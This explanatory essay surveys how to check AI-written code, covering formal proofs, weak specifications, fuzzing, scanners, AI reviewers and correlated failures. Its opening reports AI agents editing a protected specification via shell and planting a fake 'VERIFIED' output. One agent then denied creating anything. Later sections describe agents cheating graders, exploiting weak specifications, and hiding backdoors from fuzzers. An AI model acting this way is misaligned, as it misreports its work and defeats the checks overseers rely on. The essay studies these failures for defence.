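The certificate checker and the translation validator stopped all 44 attacks on them, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the surrounding software succeeded. For example, the system blocked agents from changing a frozen specification with their editing tools, but the agents could still change it with an ordinary shell command.

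The attacks on the printed verdict are the most instructive, because they left the proof intact. One altered program correctly rejected a bad certificate, but printed "VERIFIED" if a particular environment variable was set. An AI agent made this change when Philipp first let agents attack the system freely, before their safety training mostly stopped them. The agent's final report stated that it had created nothing.

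After Philipp fixed the gaps, none of the planted defects passed. But he designed the fixes around these attacks, and the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could find another way to edit the protected files. A company that copies this design should keep the specification, the checker and the code that reports the verdict on a machine the generator cannot write to.

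The agents' own tests passed work that was wrong. Reviewers rejected the agents' formal description of Verus's translation in four of six reviews, while the agents' validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, they found that two parts of the system could read the same specially written name differently, so a false proof could be certified. In one parser, the agents' tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

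Philipp cannot tell whether the agents made honest mistakes or gamed the tests. Either way, a company should not accept a generator's own tests as proof that its code works. Nearly all the independent reviewing agents ran on the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, so they may have had the same blind spots.

### lean-zip: trying to break a proved program

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems covers all data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level:

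$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d.$$

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes *fuzzing* the library, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. The theorems and documentation were removed so that the Claude agent doing the work would not learn of the proofs and give up early. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

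One was in the Lean *runtime*, C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store $n$ bytes of data, the runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes. A 64-bit number cannot exceed $2^{64} - 1$ and starts again from zero after that, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum is

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, but the program may then write far more, overwriting the memory that follows. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false, enormous size listed for its contents can trigger this.

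The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which also used the size stated in the file without checking it. If the stated size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the parser tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The agents had proved nothing about this parser.

The clean fuzzing result for the verified code is only modest evidence for the proofs. Lean manages memory automatically and guards against reading outside an array, so most memory errors would be unlikely in lean-zip even without the theorem. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem concerns recovering the original data.

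The two faults are more useful to a company that buys proved code. The company should ask which files the theorems cover, and test the remaining files and the runtime as it would any other software.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A proved program can still misbehave if the runtime has a fault, and a fault in the proof tools can make a false statement look proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a fault that let the proof tool Lean accept a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

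Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by compiling and running it. The `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on the compiled result. The two methods disagreed for one function that extracts part of a string. When the function was called to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. A proof could therefore show that the same text was both empty and not empty, and that contradiction could be used to prove any statement.

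The fault was in the compiled version of the string function. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that checks each step of a proof, worked correctly. When a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean records the compiled result as an extra *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the list for this proof included the extra axiom as well as Lean's three standard ones. A company that refused proofs with non-standard axioms would have rejected this proof.

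The Lean developers fixed the mismatch five days after Trail of Bits reported it, but every stable version up to 4.33.1 has the flaw. Trail of Bits came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A capable generator could find similar flaws, so a company should update its proof tools promptly and, for important code, check each proof with a second kernel implementation.

### How much code can AI prove?

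Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine models to write programs and prove that the programs met them. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 18% of the Lean tasks. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to a solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of it.

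Eight months later, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. With five attempts and no reasoning beforehand, close to the original conditions, the model solved 24.6%. When it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of theorems, it solved 60.3% with a limit of ten calls to the model and 95.0% with a limit of fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model better tools and more time.

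Agents also do well at proving that existing human-written code is correct. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) report that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proved every statement they gave it, including all 318 in a collection where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, the best agent solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects.

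Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents the outlines of 43 software repositories, with 2,705 specifications in all. The agents had 90 minutes for each repository to write the code and prove that it met the specifications. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. There were ten repositories that no agent completed, even when it had the finished code and had to write only the proofs.

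The average repository had 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete a repository of that size only about once in 5,000 tries, since $0.873^{63} \approx 0.0002$. It did far better because its failures were concentrated in a few repositories. The unproved specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants, so retrying each one separately would not have helped. The grader also rejected 14% of the remaining specifications because the agent had tried to cheat. Newer models would probably complete more repositories.

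Most programming work starts from a request in English, and the code has to fit into a large existing project. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real problem reports from Python projects. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input. When given a correct formal specification, the model resolved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0%.

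Those results show that working towards a proof can catch errors that a good set of tests misses. But the verifiers could not check the Python projects directly. The proofs covered a separate version of the new code and relied on assumptions about the existing functions it called. Ma and colleagues used tests and AI reviewers, not proofs, to check that this version matched the Python.

Some real code is still hard to verify formally. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, calls the first results on a widely used cryptography library weak. Tan also found that models trained to satisfy a verifier learned to exploit weak specifications.

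### Does Rice's theorem make this impossible?

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever leaks invoices. Suppose such a test existed. Take any harmless program $M$ and write a new program that runs $M$ and then, if $M$ finishes, leaks every invoice. The new program leaks invoices exactly when $M$ finishes, so the test would also reveal whether $M$ finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

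*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". By this argument, using a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit the first would be just as hard to verify.

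The argument holds for a test that must give the right answer for every program, but a software buyer does not need such a test, because the buyer can refuse any program that comes without a proof. A sound checker then only has to decide whether the supplied proof is valid for that program, and it always finishes because a proof has a finite number of steps.

The drawback is that the buyer will reject some safe programs. This matters less when a generator writes the code, because it can write a different program for the same job. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent did this, replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their simpler versions, but only 201 for the original algorithms. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

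Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed system can be verified at a given moment. A system that modifies itself is harder to verify, because no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive the next change. A buyer can deal with this by treating every new version as a new program and refusing to run it until it has its own proof. This is practical for an invoice service with weekly releases, but not for a system that must rewrite itself and act on the change immediately.

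## Does a proved program do what was wanted?

A proof shows that a program meets its *specification*, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. If the specification leaves out something important, a faulty program can still have a valid proof.

### The largest number in a list

Suppose a company wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the generator writes it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A *postcondition* states what must be true of the result when the function finishes.

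If the generator writes no postcondition, Dafny will accept a function whose only line returns 0. Dafny still checks that the function finishes and never reads outside the list, and this function passes both checks, but the proof establishes nothing about the answer.

Suppose the generator adds the postcondition that the output is not negative. The function that always returns 0 passes again, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example of a postcondition that is too weak. The postcondition is also wrong, because it forbids the right answer for the list −5, −3.

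A good postcondition for a non-empty list $L$ has two parts. The result $r$ must satisfy

$$r \in L \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge x \ \text{ for every } x \in L.$$

Without the first part, the function could return a number larger than anything in the list. Without the second, it could return whichever number comes first.

A saboteur can also exploit gaps like these. If the specification of the invoice function requires only that owners get their invoices, a version that also releases any invoice in response to a secret string will pass. To rule out that backdoor, the specification must also require that *only* the owner can get the invoice.

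### How much does "verified" tell a buyer?

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often proofs establish this little. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow another team's published method for writing verified programs, making ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming tasks. They counted how many programs Dafny accepted, how many of those had any postcondition, and how many had one that referred to a named definition in a separate specification.

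| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The model was probably copying the example in its instructions, which had no postcondition, only sample inputs with expected outputs. When Dafny verifies a program, it assumes that the program produces the expected outputs, and it checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were good, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests. But a buyer who saw "99.1% verified" would greatly overestimate what the proofs contributed.

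The 1.9% can mislead in the other direction. A function that doubles a number $x$ might have the postcondition $r = 2x$, which refers to no named definition but fully determines the result. Conversely, a postcondition can refer to a named definition that is always true. A missing tie is therefore a reason to look more closely, but does not by itself show that a proof is empty. The more informative figure is that 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs have no postcondition at all.

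Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component whose proof lacks the tie. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Inadequate specifications are an obvious possible cause, but the failures could also come from the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects each program to the tests, or the tests themselves. The study does not separate these causes.

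On its second set of tasks, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed further checks of the specification itself. Many of the programs were apparently right even though their specifications would have allowed wrong ones.

### Testing a specification

Post2Exe, one of those further checks, turns a postcondition into a small program that accepts or rejects a proposed output for a given input. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program should accept 7 and reject 0, 3 and 8. The rule "not negative" accepts all four, so it fails the test. This test is easy to understand, but it catches only the mistakes that someone thought to include among the wrong answers.

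Testers can also damage the program on purpose and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not cover whatever they damaged. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers did this to IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. They disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification because its specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. In a payment service, a fault like that could charge a customer twice. Another team found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

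Sometimes the proof still succeeds because the change made no difference, as when $x + x$ replaces $2x$. DafnyCert, the tool that Silva and colleagues built, therefore runs the original and altered programs on the same inputs and looks for different answers. One of its examples is a function that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and an altered version returns 0, but Dafny accepts both. The altered program and the input form a certificate that the specification is weak, which anyone can check by running Dafny.

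Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input. To prove strength, DafnyCert has Dafny compare two calls to the function with the same input. Dafny may use only the postcondition $Q$, not the function's code, and must prove for every valid input $x$ that

$$Q(x, y_1) \ \text{ and } \ Q(x, y_2) \quad\text{imply}\quad y_1 = y_2.$$

The two-part rule for the largest number passes. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ both satisfy it, both are in the list and each is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. The rule "not negative" fails because 0 and 7 both satisfy it.

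The team produced certificates for 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. The functions were small exercises, and one benchmark included weak specifications on purpose, so the figure does not apply to industrial software. The errors in the benchmarks' labels are more worrying. Among files with a single function, a language model had labelled 359 specifications strong, but 252 of them (70.2%) were weak. Human annotators had made the same mistake 19 times in the other benchmark.

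A strong specification can still be wrong. If a company wants the largest number in a list, a specification that requires the smallest is strong but useless. Some weak specifications are fine. For example, a specification for sorting customers by city can allow two customers from the same city to appear in either order.

Two people can also find errors by writing specifications separately and having a solver search for a case that one specification accepts and the other rejects. If the program should return the largest number in a list, one person might forbid empty lists and the other might require the answer 0 for them. The disagreement shows that nobody had decided how the program should handle an empty list. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specifications are right, especially if the same language model wrote both.

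### Who should write the specification?

A complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself, as Livshits argues in *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post on Imperial College London's website. Companies will therefore be tempted to have the generator write the specification as well as the code. That is risky if the generator's goal is a successful proof, because weakening the specification is often the easiest way to get one.

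*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards for a specification that the model receives in advance. The system compares the file before and after the model has worked on it, and rejects the new version if any of the original conditions is missing. It also rejects commands that make Dafny accept a statement without proof. The model could still keep the condition "the result is the largest" and redefine "largest" so that every number qualifies. A second language model looks for tricks of this kind. DafnyCert requires its certificates to match the original file byte for byte outside a few marked regions. A company should prefer this stricter comparison, since it does not depend on another model's judgment.

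Protecting the specification from later changes doesn't help if the first version was wrong. Silva and colleagues looked at ten tasks where a language model had written one specification meant to be strong and one meant to be weak, and the "weak" one turned out to be strong. In five of the ten, the specification meant to be strong had no postcondition.

A generator can still write a useful first draft of the specification if a person reviews it before coding begins, as in Philipp's system. That person has to know the business well enough to decide questions such as whether an accountant may see a client's invoices. If nobody decides them until the code exists, the specification may describe whatever the code does.

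### Time, memory and side channels

Most specifications describe only a program's answers. Breen and colleagues' system proved solutions to 127 easy and medium competition problems, but only 38 of them passed the competition's own tests. Another 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. Part of the delay came from translating Dafny into Python, which can produce slow code. The rest arose because the specifications set no limits on time or memory, so the model could use a slow method that was easier to prove correct. A specification can limit the number of steps a program takes, but converting steps into seconds also requires a model of the computer.

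Programs can also leak secrets through a *side channel*, a route other than their output, such as their running time. Suppose a function checks a password of 16 lower-case letters and digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong character. A guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time, in at most 16 × 36 = 576 guesses instead of about 8 × 10^24.

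This function could have a flawless proof that it accepts the right password and nothing else. The specification would be strong, since it allows only one answer to each guess. To rule out the leak, though, the specification has to compare pairs of runs. For any guess, and any two passwords that the guess does not match, it must require the function to take the same time. Even then, the compiler or the processor may reintroduce a timing difference that is not in the source code.

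A program's effects on machines and people are even harder to prove. A proof can show that a program sends the command to open a valve, but whether the valve opens, and what happens next, depends on things outside the program.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring the outside world into the proof. Joar Skalse, whose 2023 post suggested having opaque models write transparent systems, is one of the two lead authors. Their framework has three components:

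- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or some other guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee can take the form of a limit on probability. If $M$ is the world model, the verifier shows that

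$$P_M(\text{the system violates the specification}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where society should ideally decide how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

A tank of gas shows how the components fit together. The safety specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. In the world model, the program reads the pressure once a second, the reading is off by at most 0.2 bar, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the relief valve takes at most a second to open, after which the pressure stops rising. The program opens the valve when the reading reaches 8.8 bar. At worst, one reading falls just short of 8.8 when the true pressure is almost 9.0. By the next reading the pressure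 is almost 9.5, and by the time the valve is open it is almost 10. The specification therefore holds in every case the model allows.

The proof needs only limits that the real tank's pressure never exceeds, not an exact prediction. Specialists call such limits a *sound overapproximation*. If a faulty pump raises the pressure by 2 bar a second, the proof still holds for the model, but the real tank could reach 13 bar. Similarly, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that when an AI agent plans inside a simulation verified to follow its declared rules exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification or in how the agent perceives its surroundings.

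### Dickson's criticism and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

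Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the world models or collect the measurements they need. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that machines that make DNA could come with a proven limit on the risk of harm. Dickson replies that knowing what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He expects AI to help with such modelling only once it is far beyond human ability, which would be too late. Even with a finished proof, a buyer could not easily confirm that the machine matches the one the proof describes.

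Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answered these points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a safe model can be much cruder than a full simulation. For example, to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as a sound checker rejects some safe programs. Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard at present. The scheme also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had mentioned another, in which somebody inserts a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

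Dickson's claim that most supporters of the framework expect failure rates of 0% is less convincing. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment that the framework allows the specification to include a probability of harm. Still, a proof that this probability is at most 1% is only as reliable as the world model it relies on.

Ammann proposes handling errors in the model by monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller if the measurements stop fitting the model. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the idea of monitoring but objected that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful because it can check assumptions that the proof has to take for granted, such as the assumption that the pressure in the tank never rises by more than 0.5 bar a second. The monitor must react in time,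 and the backup controller must be able to prevent the harm.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether proofs can cover human behavior. Ammann recommends the framework for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not consider it suitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how one could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A company could prove that its program sends each customer at most one payment reminder a week, but it could not prove that the reminders won't distress any customer.

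### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's other lead author. The plan was to have AI control important physical systems under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

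In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely. Part of the new work aims to help people examine specifications because, in the plan's words, trust "concentrates into the specs".

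ARIA attributes the change mainly to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's objections, so the change does not settle the argument about physical systems. But it does move the programme towards work that some critics accept. Dickson thinks verifying the code of important systems is worthwhile, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to build verified software, though not to replace other AI safety work.

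According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for that call states that a central team of attackers will test every verified system. They will be free to try attacks that the specifications don't cover.

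## What can be checked when there is no proof?

Most code reaches production without a proof. To check it, a company has to run it, scan it or have somebody read it. Each method catches real flaws but has gaps that the company can know about in advance.

### Running the code

An *example test* gives a program one input and compares the result with the expected answer. For the invoice function, a test might request invoice 1042 and compare the reply with the stored document. These tests run quickly and show exactly what went wrong. But a few dozen of them cover only a tiny part of what customers might type, and a generator that writes its own tests may check the wrong things. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes a framework for autonomous programming in which a feature passed 38 tests but did not work at all.

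A *property-based test* states a rule that the code must follow, such as "no customer ever receives another customer's invoice", instead of the expected output for a particular input. A program checks the rule on thousands of random inputs. A specification contains the same kind of rule, so writing the test is a step towards a proof. But the test tries only a sample of the inputs, while a proof would cover all of them. A weak rule also lets bad programs through, just as a weak postcondition does.

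*Fuzzing*, which exposed the two faults around lean-zip's proved code, also generates inputs automatically, but it uses each run to guide the next. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used the fuzzer AFL++ to help select programming problems. AFL++ changes an existing input at random, runs the program and records which path the program took. If the path is new, the fuzzer keeps the input and changes it further. Over many runs, this reaches code that a human tester may never think to test. However, many of the inputs break rules that real inputs follow, so Nogueira and colleagues built their final tests another way. Fuzzers also look mainly for crashes, endless loops and memory errors, which can be recognised without knowing the right answer. A function that returns the wrong customer's invoice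 does not crash, so the fuzzer needs a stated property to detect the error.

Fuzzing can expose some backdoors that random tests would miss. Suppose a secret string of 16 characters makes the function release any invoice. If the code compares the characters in 16 separate steps, each correct character leads to a new path, so the fuzzer can find the string one character at a time. If the code instead compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole string with a stored value, a nearly correct guess looks the same as a completely wrong one, and fuzzing is no better than random guessing. A competent saboteur would use the fingerprint, although somebody reading the code might wonder why an invoice function needs one.

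In *differential testing*, a tester runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If one is a trusted reference, such as the old system that the generator is rewriting, it supplies the right answer for every random input. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language on the same task, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and compared each result with a reference. Forty-eight programs passed 200 random tests, but 21 of those failed at least once in a million further tests.

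The worst program failed on 10,469 of the million inputs, or about 1%. Its chance of passing 200 random tests was

$$(1 - 0.010469)^{200} \approx 12\%.$$

A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million would pass a test of about 200 random inputs 92% of the time. Without a reference to compare outputs against, somebody would have had to work out the right answers by hand, which would have been impractical for a million inputs.

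The new program can differ from the reference and still be correct. Two of the 15 launch conditions allowed different ways of measuring an angle, which gave different results in borderline cases. Most new software also has no reference to compare with.

### Scanners and the 97.8% figure

Static analysis needs no test inputs, but it finds only the kinds of flaw that its rules cover. Semgrep and CodeQL missed many of the programs that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers judged vulnerable. The miss rate was much higher in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), where six scanning tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, together missed 88 (97.8%) of the 90 programs with flaws that a solver confirmed. Those 90 came from a set of 250 programs written by five older models.

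Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and the solver is part of the analysis tool, COBALT, that the study promotes. COBALT first searches a program for suspicious patterns, such as C code that reserves memory for $n$ whole numbers without limiting $n$. It then asks z3 whether any $n$ makes the size calculation go wrong. With four bytes per number and 32-bit arithmetic, $n = 2^{30} + 1$ does:

$$4 \times (2^{30} + 1) = 2^{32} + 4 \equiv 4 \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

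The program reserves 4 bytes and may then write more than a billion numbers. Lean's runtime had the same kind of fault. Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven findings of various types, and six attempts succeeded.

Even so, "formally proven exploitable" is too strong. The solver may give $n$ any value, so its answer does not show that an attacker could make $n$ that large in the finished system. The example also depends on 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, and the result would not wrap around.

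The comparison also favours COBALT, because the 90 flaws are all ones that COBALT confirmed. The other tools' 97.8% miss rate means they are nearly useless against the flaws COBALT was built to find, mostly unsafe size calculations, but it doesn't measure how many security flaws they miss in general. Semgrep's two catches were accidental, since it had warned about a different function in the same programs. Adding more scanners helps little if none of them has a rule for the flaw.

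### What AI reviewers catch

Blain and Noiseux also asked each model to review the security of flawed programs it had written, 89 in total. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. This suggests that models can often recognise a flaw they have just written, though the test included only flawed programs, so a reviewer that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

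In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) assembled more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether the code met the request. The models frequently rejected correct code, and did so more often when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. Jin and Chen suggest testing both the original code and the proposed fix before accepting a rejection.

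False alarms matter because dangerous flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes contain a dangerous flaw, and a reviewer catches 79% of those but also rejects 10% of the sound changes. It will raise 79 real alarms and 990 false ones. Developers who find that about 13 of every 14 alarms are false will soon stop investigating them.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, built from 174 pull requests in open-source Python projects that each introduced a bug developers later found and fixed. The best of nine AI reviewing systems identified the bug in about a third of cases. The two best did better on severe bugs, finding 46% and 49% of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A company that chooses a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound could easily choose one that finds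 few bugs.

The benchmark has no score for human reviewers, but all 174 bugs had already got past whatever review the projects carried out, so finding a third of them is useful. Newer models than the ones tested, such as GPT-5.2, may find more.

Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, measured the reverse by testing whether eight models could find issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. The models found 15% to 31% of these issues when given only the changed lines, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. People and models evidently notice different things, so replacing either with the other would mean missing some issues.

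Conventional tools also help models find errors. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), IBM researchers report that four AI judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors in 100 generated COBOL programs. When the researchers added hints from a rule-based checker to the prompt, the best judge found 74%.

### How much can people read?

Human review has become scarce where AI writes most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. They reached the target ten months later. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

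The company covered most of the gap with AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but the pattern suggests that people met the extra demand mainly by reading less closely.

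The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is poor evidence about security, though, because an insecure function can work normally until somebody attacks it.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter in AI research repositories. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI-written changes overall received less review than others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so contributors' habits may explain it better than the code does.

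### Why checks fail together

If three reviewers each miss one flaw in ten and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one flaw in 1,000. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable in the same way through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on every answer.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs really fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the missile-interceptor program that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding agents. Each version had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more. If version $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of the inputs and failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

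$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - p_j).$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would lead us to expect more than one to fail on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Yet 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

The students had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts without copying from each other. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180.

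Ron and colleagues found the same pattern in code written by agents. They found 429 inputs on which two or more of their 48 programs failed, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs shared one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. They should have calculated the smallest circle that contains the points, which is much smaller for a long, flat triangle. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

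Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. But the worst program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average per program would have been about 173. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own and so could always outvote the third. Voting works well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a misunderstanding that most of the programs share.

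Nogueira and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a company would most want an independent check. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

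AI reviewers also overlap in their errors and findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. In the paper's own experiment, two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their combined findings, while two reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A second model therefore adds some findings, but these figures include false alarms and do not measure how often both models miss a flaw. A company will probably gain more by adding a different kind of check, as the COBOL researchers did.

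### What retries do

An agent whose code fails a check usually edits the code and tries again. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one bad program in 1,000. The chance that it accepts at least one of 1,000 independent bad programs is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

How much a pass is worth therefore depends on how often the generator produces good programs. Let $g$ be the share of its attempts that are good, and suppose that the check accepts all of these. If the agent stops at the first pass, the chance that the accepted program is bad is

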